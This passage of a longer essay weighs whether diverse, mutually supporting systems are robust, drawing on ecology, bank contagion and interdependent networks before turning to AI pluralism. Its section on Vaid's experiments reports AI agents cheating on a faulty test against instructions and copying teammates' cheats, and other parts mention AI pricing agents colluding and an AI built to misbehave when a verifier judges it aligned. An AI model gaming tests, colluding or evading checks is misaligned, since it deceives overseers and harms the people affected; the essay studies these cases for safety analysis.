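Predation stabilises because it corrects itself. If rabbits become more common, foxes multiply and eat more rabbits, which brings the rabbits back down. Mutualism, in which both species benefit, amplifies changes instead. If bees become rarer, fewer flowers set seed, and the bees then have less to eat. The benefits are also all positive, so they add up instead of partly cancelling out, and their total grows with SC rather than its square root. Mutualism is thus the least stable of the relationships that Allesina and Tang compared, which is a problem for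 an argument that relies on mutual support.

Some forms of support are less fragile than mutualism. Suppose that several villages share grain, and that a village with more than its neighbour hands over part of the difference. The transfer adds to one village's stock exactly what it takes from the other's. Near equilibrium, this sharing can't make the villages unstable, however many take part. Their total stock recovers from a bad harvest as fast as it would without sharing, and the differences between villages shrink faster. The bees and flowers are more fragile because each needs the other to thrive, so a shortfall in one causes a new shortfall in the other.

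Many networks of plants and pollinators are nested, meaning that a specialist's partners are a subset of a generalist's. Ecologists disagree about whether nesting makes these networks more stable. Several studies had concluded that it does, and Bastolla and colleagues argued in 2009 that it reduces competition and increases biodiversity. Allesina and Tang found that nesting makes the networks slightly less stable, because the generalists at the centre receive so many positive effects. They acknowledge that their comparison gives every link the same average strength, whereas generalists in nature usually interact more weakly with each partner, which could affect the result.

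Researchers disagree partly about what to measure. Two possible measures are how many species can coexist and whether a given set of species returns to equilibrium after a small disturbance. In 2014, Rohr, Saavedra and Bascompte asked how far conditions can change before a mutualistic network loses any species, which is closer to what engineers mean by robustness. They found that the network structures observed in nature do well by that measure.

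### Banks that share their losses

The villages can share safely as long as none of them runs out of grain. Banks sometimes run out of money, and the financial crisis that began in 2007 led several researchers to ask how one bank's failure causes another's. Haldane and May (2011) used ecology to study this question in *Systemic risk in banking ecosystems*. Andrew Haldane worked at the Bank of England, and Robert May had devised the criterion discussed earlier.

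In their simplified model, banks lend to one another and also hold outside assets, such as loans to households. Suppose a bank has assets of 100, of which 20 are loans to other banks. It owes 20 to other banks and 76 to depositors, which leaves 4 of its own capital. If its outside assets lose a fifth of their value, or 16, the bank fails. Its capital absorbs 4, and the banks that lent to it lose the other 12. If there are two lenders, each loses 6, more than its own capital of 4, so both fail as well. If there are five, each loses 2.4 and survives. More links thus mean smaller losses for each lender.

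Two other channels don't weaken in this way. A failing bank may sell its assets quickly, which lowers their price for every bank that holds them, and the price falls more steeply as more banks fail. Frightened banks may also stop lending to one another. When one calls in its loans, the banks that relied on them call in their own. Haldane and May think that falling asset prices are almost surely a more important channel than unpaid loans, and they report that many people considered the loss of lending the most important feature of the crisis.

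Even sharing losses helps only up to a point. *Systemic Risk and Stability in Financial Networks* (Acemoglu, Ozdaglar and Tahbaz-Salehi, 2015) models banks that borrow from one another to invest in projects and may have to liquidate those projects early, at a loss, to pay their debts. When shocks are small, the safest network is one in which every bank owes money equally to all the others, because the spare funds of healthy banks absorb the losses. The most fragile is a ring, in which each bank owes everything to one neighbour. When shocks are large enough to exhaust the spare funds, dense links spread the failure, and banks do better in separate groups with few claims between groups.

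A simple example shows why. Ten banks can each absorb a loss of 4. One suffers a larger loss and splits it equally among all members of its group, including itself. The table shows how many banks fail.

| Size of each group | Loss of 15 | Loss of 30 | Loss of 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

One large group is best for a loss of 30 and worst for a loss of 60. Pairs are worse than no sharing in every column, because the partner is too weak to help and fails too. The best size depends on which shocks are likely. If nine crises in ten bring a loss of 15 and the tenth a loss of 60, the single group loses an average of one bank per crisis, the same as with no sharing. Splitting the banks into groups of five reduces the average to half a bank, and all ten never fail together.

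In the model of Acemoglu and colleagues, weak links between banks protect other banks because more of the loss falls on the failing bank's senior creditors, who could be its depositors or workers. If regions of a civilisation separated themselves in the same way, the people inside a failing region would bear more of the harm.

### Banks that diversify in the same way

Mutual support can also make systems more alike. Each bank can reduce its own risk by spreading its money over many assets, but if all banks spread it the same way, they end up with the same portfolio. Haldane and May illustrate this with N banks and N unrelated assets. Each asset has a small probability ε of falling far enough to ruin a bank that holds nothing else. If each bank holds a different asset, one bank fails with probability ε and all of them fail with probability ε^N. If every bank holds an equal share of every asset,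 all the banks fail together, with probability

(Nε)^N / N!.

For two banks and an ε of 1 per cent, the results are as follows:

| | A given bank fails | Both banks fail |
|---|---|---|
| Each holds a different asset | 1% | 0.01% |
| Both hold half of each asset | 0.02% | 0.02% |

Spreading the money makes each bank fifty times less likely to fail, but doubles the chance that both fail together. With these figures, keeping the banks different is better only if losing both does at least about 200 times as much harm as losing one. That may be doubtful for two ordinary banks, but it is easy to believe when the second failure removes the last system that could rebuild the first.

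Beale, Rand and colleagues (2011), in *Individual versus systemic risk and the Regulator's Dilemma*, study this conflict between what suits each bank and what suits the system. They assume that economic disruption tends to grow disproportionately as more banks fail at once. In their models, the banks' overall level of risk and the diversity of their holdings largely explain the expected cost of multiple failures. They suggest that regulators could encourage banks to diversify in different ways, which might make the system more stable or reduce the extra capital it needs.

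Banks have little reason to stay different from one another. VoxEU's *Regulators should encourage more diversity in the financial system* points out that a government is likely to bail out banks that fail together, which rewards them for taking the same risks. A bank also ignores the danger it creates for others by becoming more like them. Before the crisis, according to Haldane and May, banks increasingly relied on the same kinds of funding and complex securities, and managed their risks with the same kind of model.

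Scientists disagree about how far to trust such simple models. Scientific American's *Can ecological models explain global financial markets--and make them more stable?* quotes the physicist Neil Johnson, who wanted rigorous statistical validation before anyone based policy on a toy model, and asked who would fly in a paper plane scaled up to the size of a 747. His objection applies to the exact figures, including the 200 above, but the direction of the effect is less doubtful because it requires only that banks copy a strategy that is safe for each of them.

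### Networks that need each other

Systems can depend on each other to function, as well as for money. A power station needs a communications network to control it, and the network needs electricity. *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues, 2009) models two random networks in which every node depends on one partner in the other network. A node works only if its partner works and it belongs to the largest connected cluster in its own network. When nodes fail in the first network, their partners in the second fail too. This cuts off more nodes in the second network, so their partners in the first fail, and the cycle repeats.

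A single random network keeps a large connected cluster as long as its nodes have more than one link on average. Two interdependent networks need about 2.45. If nodes have four links on average, a single network can lose up to 75 per cent of its nodes at random before the cluster disappears, but an interdependent pair collapses after losing about 39 per cent. The pair's cluster disappears abruptly when it still contains 31 per cent of the original nodes. After the same losses, a single network would still have about 54 per cent of its original nodes connected and would go on shrinking gradually.

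Hubs, which are nodes with very many links, hold a single network together when nodes fail at random. They become a weakness when two networks depend on each other, because a hub may rely on a node in the other network that has only one or two links, and the hub fails when that node is cut off.

*Cascading Failures in Complex Networks* (2020) cites Italy's 2003 blackout, in which failures in the power grid disrupted communications and transport, and those disruptions hastened the grid's failure. The networks in the paper's model depend on each other more than most real systems do, because their nodes have no batteries, second supplier or manual controls. But each network in the model would withstand random failures better if it didn't need the other, which is a serious problem for the premise that mutually supporting systems are more robust.

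### How cheating spread among AI agents

Links between AI agents can spread bad behaviour as well as losses. In Vaid's preregistered experiments on cheating, 20,111 agents worked on programming problems in which one test was faulty, so correct code always failed it. The instructions forbade using tricks to pass the test. An agent could accept the failure, report the fault or cheat.

The largest of the 17 experiments used 12 networks of 256 agents, with one planted cheater in each network. Every agent worked on the same problem for several rounds and saw what six neighbours had submitted in the previous round. Cheating rose in every round. The cheating rate was 44 per cent among agents with a cheating neighbour and 2 per cent among the rest. That gap can't prove contagion by itself, but other experiments changed only what agents saw. Adding one accepted cheat to a shared record of teammates'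 work raised cheating from 9 to 86 per cent in GPT-4.1 and from 17 to 58 per cent in GPT-5.6 Terra.

Catching the cheats did not stop them from spreading. An AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw the cheat in the record also cheated. Vaid suggests that the record both shows what the team tolerates and supplies a working method. If so, labelling a cheat "rejected" shows that the team does not tolerate it but leaves the method available to copy.

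The same links could carry a correction, if it came early enough. After three rounds, 30 per cent of agents were cheating in networks where the honest agents stayed silent, compared with 12 per cent where they posted warnings. In a smaller experiment, one warning held cheating to 20 per cent when the record omitted whether the cheat had succeeded. When the record showed that the system had accepted the cheat, 82 per cent cheated despite the same warning.

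Handing over to a fresh agent with only the first agent's notes reduced the spread of cheating more than marking the cheat as rejected did. Within one conversation, 70 per cent of agents that had seen an accepted cheat also cheated on a new problem, compared with 32 per cent of those that started with an empty record. After a handover, the figures were 39 and 32 per cent.

All the agents in the networks ran on a single model, so the experiment doesn't show whether a mixture of models would have slowed the spread. It might have, because Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat, and an agent like that would not pass the cheat on to its neighbours. The experiment also doesn't show how the agents should be connected. Cheating reached 26 per cent of agents in tightly clustered networks and 34 per cent in networks with random links, but there were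 too few networks to rule out chance.

### Modules and limited coupling

A module is a group of systems with strong links inside it and few or weak links to the outside. May's computer trials gave an early example of the benefits. Communities of twelve species with a connectance of 15 per cent were almost never stable, but when the same number of links joined the species into three separate groups of four, all three groups were stable 35 per cent of the time. If the groups are alike, that means each is stable about 70 per cent of the time, and at least one is stable 97 per cent of the time. May warned that such figures have only qualitative significance, but they show that separation stops an unstable group from destabilising the others.

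Modules help most when their members also differ. Scheffer and colleagues argued in 2012 that varied, modular systems tend to adjust to stress gradually, as one part after another gives way. In uniform and tightly connected systems, neighbours keep repairing local damage, which can hide how close the system is to collapse until the stress becomes too great and everything fails at once. Schweitzer describes a model with the same pattern, in which a marginal change can take a system of equally susceptible agents from no failures to total failure. When agents vary in susceptibility, the most resistant ones survive and don't pass the failure on, much as well-capitalised banks stopped chains of bankruptcies.

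Feldman, Dant and Lutters (2018) apply the idea to machines in *Disrupting the Coming Robot Stampedes*. They imagine thousands of identical self-driving cars that all choose the same road into a wildfire, until a badly made car of another type breaks down and blocks the way. In their example, a different design interrupts a shared mistake, but much depends on luck, since the same car could have broken down on the only road out.

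Modules are hard to keep separate because some links are invisible until a shock spreads through them. Schweitzer gives the example of the 2011 tsunami that disabled three reactors at Fukushima in Japan. Public opinion and politics carried the shock to Germany, which shut down seven of its own nuclear plants within days, even though no cable or pipe connected them to the Japanese reactors.

Modules may also disappear over time. *Complexity, Concentration and Contagion* describes how finance became less modular over the past century, although simpler structures usually survive better. One explanation it offers is that governments kept widening the safety net, first with emergency loans, then with deposit insurance, and later with support on an enormous scale. That fits Frank's paradox of robustness, in which protection allows what it protects to decay.

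Limiting coupling means each system keeps enough reserves to run alone for a while, has more than one supplier for anything essential, and checks what it takes in from others. For AI agents, Vaid recommends labelling work as accepted only after it has passed hidden tests, and making sure warnings reach the team before then. Givers of aid should also set a limit on it in advance. In the example of the ten banks, giving a failing neighbour at most 3 protects a bank from the ruin it would risk by guaranteeing all the neighbour's debts.

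The power to cut off aid is also dangerous, since banks that stopped lending to protect themselves helped spread the crisis. A limit set in advance causes less panic than one each giver improvises during a crisis, but it can't help a system that needs more than the limit. In 2008 central banks provided the extra help. Schweitzer says they gave the system as a whole more time and let some smaller banks fail. Haldane and May see a similar role for central clearing houses, provided they are extremely robust. A clearing house stands between the two sides of every trade, which replaces a complex network of links with a single hub. A pluralistic system may need a few such hubs to keep its members from spreading failure to one another or withdrawing help too soon.

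## Differing goals as protection against a mistaken goal

Reserves, modules and limits on aid help when some systems fail and others still work, but not when every system works perfectly towards the wrong goal. If a city programs a thousand differently built traffic controllers to get as many cars as possible through each junction, all of them will keep pedestrians waiting, and no breakdown will alert the city to its mistake.

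Let w be the chance that an objective is mistaken, and p the chance that a design fails even though its objective is sound. If n designs serve one objective and fail independently, the chance that none of them does what people need is

w + (1 − w)pⁿ.

Adding designs shrinks the second term but never the first. If each system has its own objective, and the objectives are mistaken independently, the chance becomes

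[w + (1 − w)p]ⁿ.

With five systems, and w and p both at 10 per cent, the chance that all five fail is just over 10 per cent if they share a goal (the first formula) and about one in 4,000 if their goals differ (the second). The lower figure assumes that the mistakes are independent and that one sound system is enough. Pluralists argue that differing goals might spread the risk of error, let systems check one another, or keep open the search for better goals.

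### Spreading the risk

The argument from spreading risk has four premises.

1. Any goal that people give to powerful systems may be mistaken.
2. Different goals are mistaken in different ways.
3. A sound goal does a good deal of good even if it directs only part of the world's resources.
4. The mistaken goals waste their own share of resources without ruining the rest.

If all four hold, dividing the resources among several goals is safer than staking everything on one.

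Goals can be mistaken because people describe badly what they want. *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a game-playing agent whose designers want it to finish the game but reward it for its score. The agent may find a way to collect points indefinitely and never finish. People can also describe exactly what they want and be wrong to want it, as slaveholders were.

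The second premise is doubtful for current AI. Developers commonly train models on people's ratings of the models' answers. In *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026) point out that this merges differing preferences through an implicit voting rule instead of preserving the differences. Five companies that use the same method with similar raters may end up giving their models nearly the same goal.

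Whether the third premise holds depends on how value grows with resources. Suppose that goal A has a 60 per cent chance of being right and goal B a 40 per cent chance, and that resources used on the wrong goal are wasted. If value is proportional to resources, giving everything to A has an expected value of 0.6, while an equal split guarantees 0.5. If value grows with the square root of resources, giving everything to A is still worth 0.6 on average, but the split guarantees 0.71. Diminishing returns are plausible for a goal such as feeding people, who can eat only so much, but less so for a goal such as creating as many happy lives as possible, if each life counts as much as the last.

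The fourth premise fails for any goal whose pursuit could ruin everyone, because each further goal is then another chance of ruin.

### Can anyone guarantee a system's goal?

If engineers could guarantee that an AI system had the right goal, the first premise would be false. Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues (2026) argue in *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* that mathematics rules out such a guarantee. They assume that any AI with general intelligence must be able to carry out any computation. Alan Turing proved that no program can decide, for every program, whether that program will eventually stop. From these two points, they infer that nobody can fully predict what such an AI will do. A second system built to control it would be subject to the same limit, and so would a third built to control the second. They conclude that some misalignment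 is inevitable and that people should manage it by keeping many different AI systems in use.

Melo and colleagues accept the mathematics but reject the conclusion. They use Rice's theorem, which extends Turing's result to every non-trivial question about what programs do. Suppose a verifier could inspect any AI's code and classify it as aligned or misaligned. Someone could then write an AI that runs the verifier on its own code, misbehaves if the result is "aligned", and behaves well if it is "misaligned". So no verifier can be right about every possible AI.

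But engineers don't have to verify every possible AI, because they can build one from parts with proven properties, combined in ways that preserve those properties. In the simplest version, a model that always stops after a fixed number of steps passes its output to a judge, a program that approves or rejects it. If the judge rejects the output, the system returns a harmless one that the judge is known to approve. The system therefore never releases an output that the judge would reject, whatever the model produces.

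The guarantee can break when an agent feeds a model's outputs back into the model, because the loop may never stop and the judge assesses only single outputs. Melo and colleagues propose forcing the whole agent to stop after a limited number of steps. They also acknowledge that the main practical difficulty is defining the judge. If the definition is wrong, the filter enforces the mistake every time.

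This gives the first premise better support than undecidability does. Engineers can sometimes prove that a system meets its specification, but the proof can't show that people chose the right specification.

Undecidability doesn't favour many systems over one either. One larger program could simulate a group of interacting programs, so the same theorems apply to the group. Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues themselves argue that nobody can decide in general whether the behaviour of a group of agents will converge. By the same reasoning, no general procedure could establish that a diverse group will keep its harmful members in check.

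### Systems that check one another

The argument from mutual checking accepts that some systems will have harmful goals. It also assumes that systems with other goals will have a reason to oppose the harmful ones, notice the harm in time, and be strong enough to stop it without doing comparable harm themselves. King's College London's *Researchers argue for diversity over control in AI development* (2026) summarises the proposal as AI systems that compete and cooperate while "checking each other's extremes".

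Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues call their version agentic neurodivergence. Designers would give agents different objectives, so that one might maximise good outcomes, another follow moral rules, a third seek truth and a fourth explore new possibilities. The goals would partly overlap so that the agents could cooperate. No central controller would direct them, because the controller would itself be an agent that nobody could fully control.

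An earlier version of the paper, *Neurodivergent Influenceability as a Contingent Solution to the AI Alignment Problem* (2025), adds that if the agents' objectives are unrelated, the chance of them all turning harmful at once falls exponentially as their number grows. This is the formula pⁿ again, which holds only if the agents fail independently. Unrelated objectives don't ensure that, because agents with quite different goals may all find it useful to seize the same power and resources. The formula also gives the chance that every agent turns harmful, but a check is needed as soon as one does.

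The team tested its ideas in debates on ten ethical topics, including euthanasia, free speech and the exploitation of the Earth. One set of debates used proprietary models such as ChatGPT, and the other used open models, which anyone can download. A human expert in AI ethics tried to provoke the proprietary models. Two of the open models, Mistral-OpenOrca and TinyLlama, had instructions to argue for contrarian or extreme positions. Each debate ended after 50 comments, 45 minutes or three repetitive turns in a row.

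Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues grouped 1,029 comments into clusters by meaning and tracked each agent's opinions with an index that combined changes in meaning, tone and complexity. The open models produced more than twelve clusters, compared with at most five for the proprietary models. The open models also changed their opinions often, mostly under the influence of the two disruptive agents, while the proprietary models rarely did. The researchers conclude that the open models formed a more resilient ecosystem.

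The experiment doesn't support that conclusion, because it measured how varied the models' opinions were and how easily others could change them, not whether the models prevented any harm. No agent carried out a harmful plan that the others had to stop. The comparison between open and proprietary models is also unfair, since the open group had two disruptive AI agents and the proprietary group had one disruptive human. The earlier version acknowledges that this probably explains some of the difference.

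Agents that are easy to influence could even make a group less safe. Two of the open models, Qwen and Dolphin-Phi, agreed strongly with the disruptive agents and seldom contradicted them. An agent that can be persuaded to drop a bad position can also be persuaded to adopt one, as when the agents in Vaid's experiments copied a teammate's cheating. According to King's College London, the commercial models' rigidity made them harder to correct once off course. But the debates tested whether provocation could push models towards harmful positions, not whether argument could bring them back. Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues warn that divergence among the open models "risks misalignment if it is not controlled".

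A better test would give one agent a harmful goal and the means to pursue it, then compare how often it succeeds when the other agents all share one benign goal and when their benign goals differ. Both groups would need the same number of equally capable agents.

Systems with conflicting goals may also fail to oppose each other. Trivedi and colleagues cite studies in which AI pricing agents for competing sellers set prices above the competitive level without being told to collude. The sellers' goals conflicted because they wanted the same customers' money, but they all gained at the buyers' expense. For systems to protect people by checking each other, at least some of them must have a reason to protect the people who would be harmed.

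### A lone optimiser among others who adapt

Trivedi and colleagues argue against the alternative, a single system that optimises by itself. They call an approach to AI "solipsistic" if it treats the world as a fixed source of feedback and other actors as objects to predict. They imagine a Friday evening in San Francisco in 2027, when three competing AI reservation systems make phantom bookings to secure tables for their users. The restaurants' own AI systems respond by overbooking, and pricing algorithms react to the apparent demand. The restaurants end up fully booked but with empty tables, although every system did well by its own objective.

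They describe optimisation of this kind as self-undermining. Let J_train be a system's performance against the past behaviour of others, J_deploy its performance once they have adapted, and θ the settings that its designers adjust. The system undermines itself when

∇J_train · ∇J_deploy < 0,

which means that the adjustment that most improves performance on past data makes actual performance worse. Trivedi and colleagues prove that this happens under a few conditions. Others must respond smoothly to what the system does, the improvement must be real as long as they don't respond, and their response must cost the system more than it gained. Suppose that exploiting a pattern a little harder earns 1 if nobody reacts, but provokes a reaction that costs 1.5. A test on old data shows a gain of 1, and the system ends up 0.5 worse off.

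Trivedi and colleagues argue that even a highly intelligent system could not predict the reactions and allow for them, because nobody has data on how the world responds to a system that has never existed, people change their behaviour when they learn of a prediction, and everyone's responses could combine in too many ways to model. They add that even perfect prediction wouldn't be enough, because people in an open society must be able to contest decisions that affect them.

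The theorem holds only where others' reactions hurt the system. It doesn't apply to traffic lights, for instance, because drivers who learn their timing make them work better. The theorem also offers little protection against a singleton powerful enough to stop others from adapting. The need for legitimacy is a good reason for a society to refuse such a system, but it can't restrain one that no longer depends on anyone's consent.

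Trivedi and colleagues also consider the objection that arrangements with many actors fail in worse ways. On this view, several actors can race to the bottom, collude or deadlock, and a single well-aligned system would be easier to oversee than many poorly understood ones. They concede that decentralisation guarantees nothing by itself, but say the objection makes the wrong comparison, because a single optimiser would still have to work among people, institutions and other algorithms, and would meet the same problems without having been designed for them. They also point to regulation as evidence that societies can develop tools for managing many actors. And if the single system's alignment is subtly wrong, they argue, it has "no redundancy, no competitive pressure, and no distributed check".

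This reply is effective against a developer's plan to release one excellent model into an otherwise unchanged world. It is weaker as an argument for having many AI systems, because the failures that Trivedi and colleagues describe, from phantom bookings to high prices, mostly come from several systems interacting. Their evidence supports designing AI for a world of many actors, but does not establish how many of those actors should be AI systems with goals of their own.

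### The patchwork quilt

Two of Trivedi's co-authors had already questioned whether alignment should have a single goal. In *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) reject what they call the Axiom of Rational Convergence, the assumption that rational agents with enough time, information and freedom from bias would eventually agree on one correct set of beliefs and values. They treat it as optional, like Euclid's axiom about parallel lines, which geometers can replace to get a different but consistent geometry. They also think it fits history poorly, because deep disagreements have persisted despite better education and more information.

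Leibo and colleagues take their alternative from the philosopher Richard Rorty, who compared moral progress to sewing a large, many-coloured quilt. The patches are communities whose values remain different, and the stitches are the conventions and institutions that let them live together, such as courts, legislatures and traffic laws. A legislature can pass laws even though its members disagree on almost everything, as long as they follow its procedures. Under their proposal, AI systems would learn what is appropriate in each setting, and communities would shape the systems they use. Leibo and colleagues expect that some systems and people will always seek power, so they want many overlapping centres of authority to keep any one of them from becoming dominant.

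The patches of the quilt still have some rules in common. Each has to accept some way of settling disputes, and Leibo and colleagues also allow for condemnations of extreme acts such as war crimes. They suggest that many specialised AI systems could branch off from one general model whose provider maintains basic safety rules. A mistake in those rules would affect every patch. Differing goals protect only against errors in the parts that differ, so they offer less protection when the patches share more rules.

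Leibo and colleagues say their view isn't relativism, because people can rigorously study how well different institutions manage conflict. One reader of their essay was still unwilling to compromise with communities that regard an atrocity as essential to their culture. Preventing conflict can't be the only standard, because a society can be peaceful while it oppresses people too weak to resist.

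### Continuing the search

According to the argument from continued search, disagreement about goals is a source of information. Nobody yet knows which goals are best, and people learn this partly by living under different goals and comparing the results, which they cannot do in a world with a single goal. A world with many goals can correct its mistakes if something then leads the better goals to spread and the worse ones to disappear.

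The economist Robin Hanson argues in *Our Big Oops* that humanity has already lost much of this protection. Three hundred years ago, the world had hundreds of thousands of largely separate peasant cultures. Conditions changed slowly, and when a culture developed harmful norms, war, famine or disease often destroyed it and its neighbours took over. Those cultures have since merged into a few hundred national ones and then, in Hanson's view, into one worldwide elite culture. Because of peace and wealth, cultures now hardly ever die, while the world economy doubles in less than twenty years and activists change norms quickly. With less variety, weaker selection and faster change, norms drift in directions that make a culture less able to sustain itself.

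Hanson calls this cultural drift. It affects norms that people find hard to abandon alone, such as those about marriage and children. It doesn't affect technology or business methods, because firms can easily vary those one at a time and copy what works. Hanson sees falling fertility as the clearest symptom and expects population and innovation to decline. He expects insular religious groups such as the Amish, whose numbers double about every twenty years, to eventually replace the present culture. At that rate, a group of 300,000 would grow to almost ten billion in three centuries.

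Hanson's forecast is much less secure than the observation about variety. In *Considerations on Cultural Drift*, someone who interviewed Hanson accepts that the world has a badly adapted monoculture but doubts that anyone can project population and innovation so far ahead. Hanson relies partly on a model by the economist Charles Jones, who says that its results "are not a forecast". A critic in *Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument* argues that if the Amish replace a culture with too few children, selection is working as it should. Hanson replied that people who value parts of their present culture have reason to want it to survive, and that the fall of a global culture would do damage almost everywhere.

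That reply exposes a gap in the argument from continued search. Selection favours cultures that last and spread, which need not be the ones with the best values. Hanson suggests that weaker selection may be returning people to the ways of foragers, with more leisure and democracy and less war and domination. Many people would call those changes improvements. Famine and conquest removed cultures that couldn't feed or defend themselves, whether or not those cultures were just.

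Pluralists therefore need a better filter than survival. People could move to societies they prefer, or copy institutions that have served others well, but for both they must be free to leave and to learn what happens elsewhere. Restoring variety also has drawbacks. Hanson says that splitting the world into insular groups would greatly reduce innovation, and that reviving poverty, war and disease would have "obviously severe costs". Differing goals also might not survive competition long enough for anyone to compare them.

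### If reflection leads to the same values

If there are correct values and careful reflection tends towards them, disagreement is mostly a sign that some people are mistaken, and an arrangement that preserves the disagreement also preserves their mistakes. For example, protecting slaveholding societies in the nineteenth century as a hedge against moral error would have preserved slavery.

The best-known version for AI is coherent extrapolated volition, AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal that an AI act on what people would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were". A defender replying to Leibo and colleagues argued that this wouldn't impose agreement, since the AI would act only where people's values cohere. Leibo and colleagues answered that somebody has to estimate where they do, and will use the standards of their own culture.

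The possible gain from convergence is large. Suppose that ten societies each control a tenth of the world's resources and that only one has the right values. Without convergence, a tenth of the resources serves those values. If shared reflection has a 50 per cent chance of bringing all ten to the right values, the expected share rises to half. Convergence still has the higher expected value under the strongly diminishing returns assumed earlier, where a tenth of the resources produces about a third of the possible value. Pluralists have to reply either that the chance of success is much lower, or that convergence on the wrong values is too dangerous a risk because nobody would be left to object.

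They can also point out that agreement isn't always a sign of truth. Suppose that three groups choose between two sets of values and that each has a 70 per cent chance of choosing correctly. If they reflect independently and all agree, the chance that they are right is 93 per cent. If two of them copy the third, all three will always agree, but the chance that they are right is still 70 per cent. Trivedi and colleagues cite evidence that AI models already draw people's language towards the models' own patterns, so some future agreement could come from copying.

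Someone who believes in convergence therefore has a reason to keep groups separate while they reflect, and to distrust agreement reached too easily. This reason lasts only until independent groups have examined a goal thoroughly and all rejected it. After that, keeping some systems devoted to the goal is a poor hedge, and the resources would do more good elsewhere.

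## Whether a world of competing systems stays diverse

The argument for pluralism depends on different goals surviving until someone discovers that one of those goals was a mistake, which could take centuries. Competition could eliminate the differences before then. If systems that pursue only growth expand slightly faster than the rest, a pluralistic arrangement can become uniform even if no shock occurs and no one chooses uniformity.

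### One per cent a round

Suppose that every system's resources grow by the same factor each round, but that some systems then spend 1 per cent of what they have on something their rivals ignore, such as leisure or the welfare of animals. Call these systems the carers. The rivals reinvest everything. If the carers start with 99 per cent of all resources, their share after t rounds is

99 × 0.99^t / (99 × 0.99^t + 1).

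They still have 97 per cent after 100 rounds, so the decline is easy to miss. They fall below half after about 457 rounds and have only 0.4 per cent after 1,000. They keep their majority for four and a half centuries if a round lasts a year, but for only fifteen months if the systems are software that can copy itself and a round lasts a day.

Bostrom (2004) points out in *The Future of Human Evolution* that a group can lose share without dying out. If resources grow by 2 per cent a round, the carers are about 17,000 times richer after 1,000 rounds, even with only 0.4 per cent of the total. Bostrom would still call this a disaster, because the rivals use up resources that the carers would have put to better use. A pluralist who wants the minority only as a store of alternatives might tolerate this outcome, but such a small minority could hardly stop the others from overruling it.

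The argument depends on several assumptions, and the carers can do much better if one of them fails:

- Strategies must be heritable, so that a system's copies and successors keep to them. If half of one per cent of the rivals' resources passed to converts each round, the carers' share would stop falling at one half.
- Nobody must punish the rivals. If they lost more than 1 per cent a round in fines, they would grow more slowly than the carers. With a one-in-ten chance of being caught each round, the fine would have to exceed 10 per cent of a rival's resources.
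- There must be no niches, meaning ways of making a living that competitors can't easily take over. If the carers earned a bonus that rose towards 2 per cent a round as they became rarer, they would keep about half of everything.
- The contest must go on long enough. If it ends after 100 rounds, the carers have lost very little.

The 1 per cent must also be a cost that brings no return. A firm that treats its staff well may recover the money because they stay longer and work better.

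### What competition could remove

Bostrom imagines uploads, people who exist as software, buying mental abilities from specialists. They might start by outsourcing arithmetic or putting thoughts into words, and eventually some pay a module to run their lives. Those who prefer to do everything themselves slowly lose out to competitors. The result could be a technologically advanced society in which nobody is conscious. In a second scenario the workers remain conscious, but drudgery has replaced play, love and art. Bostrom doesn't predict either outcome, and says only that there is no strong reason to assume that evolution would avoid them.

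In *Can goodness compete?* (2025), a talk on the long-term future after advanced AI, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith separates two problems that such stories tend to mix. The first is a race that leaves everyone worse off, such as an arms race. All the participants would prefer to stop, so an agreement could help them all. The second arises when having good values is itself a competitive disadvantage.

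Good values need not be a handicap if a system that holds them can copy whatever its ruthless rivals do and pursue those values only after it has won. This is the strategy-stealing assumption, which Carlsmith takes from the AI researcher Paul Christiano. In the worked example, the carers would reinvest everything until the contest ended, and only then use what they had gained. They would have to keep their values intact throughout, and Bostrom doubts that values reliably survive long periods of growth and learning.

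Carlsmith's main counterexample is a "locust", a value system whose only goal is to spread as fast as possible. A locust might burn a whole galaxy to reach the next one 1 per cent faster. A system that aimed to fill the galaxy with happy lives couldn't copy this without destroying what it was competing for, and it couldn't negotiate a truce because the locust would rather race. Copying also fails if the winning strategy requires lying or cruelty and good agents refuse to take part in it.

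In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) apply similar reasoning to existing institutions. They argue that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well partly because they depend on people to run. Wages have made up about 60 per cent of American national income for over a century, and consumer spending accounts for about 70 per cent of it. If AI does most of the work, this dependence ends. Firms that insist on close human oversight lose business to firms that don't, and a state funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to listen to its citizens. These pressures also reinforce one another, since companies that profit from replacing people can use the money to influence politics and public opinion.

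In the milder outcome, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, people stay rich but direct a shrinking part of the economy. In the severe one, absolute disempowerment, AI systems outbid people for land and energy until people struggle to meet basic needs. Neither outcome requires an AI that seeks power. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) define control as the ability to set goals and reliably achieve them. They agree that people could lose control without any AI gaining it.

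This is a serious problem for pluralists, because a world with hundreds of very different AI systems could still go through this whole process, and the diversity among the machines wouldn't preserve human influence. But Kulveit and colleagues describe a chain of plausible incentives without measuring how strong they are. Where human oversight catches expensive mistakes, for example, firms that keep it may do better than firms that drop it. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, also points out that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI, much as the worked example assumes that the rounds continue.

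### Tang and Plex on local stewards

In a 2025 dialogue, Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first digital minister, and Plex, a pseudonymous AI safety researcher, discussed whether communities could resist this kind of selection. Tang proposes to start with existing technology, by making the algorithms that recommend posts and videos serve their users. Communities would then use the improved algorithms to coordinate better. Only after that would they create more capable AI stewards, each looking after one community. Tang calls the stewards kami, after the local spirits of Japanese tradition, and says that each is "bound to a particular web of relationships".

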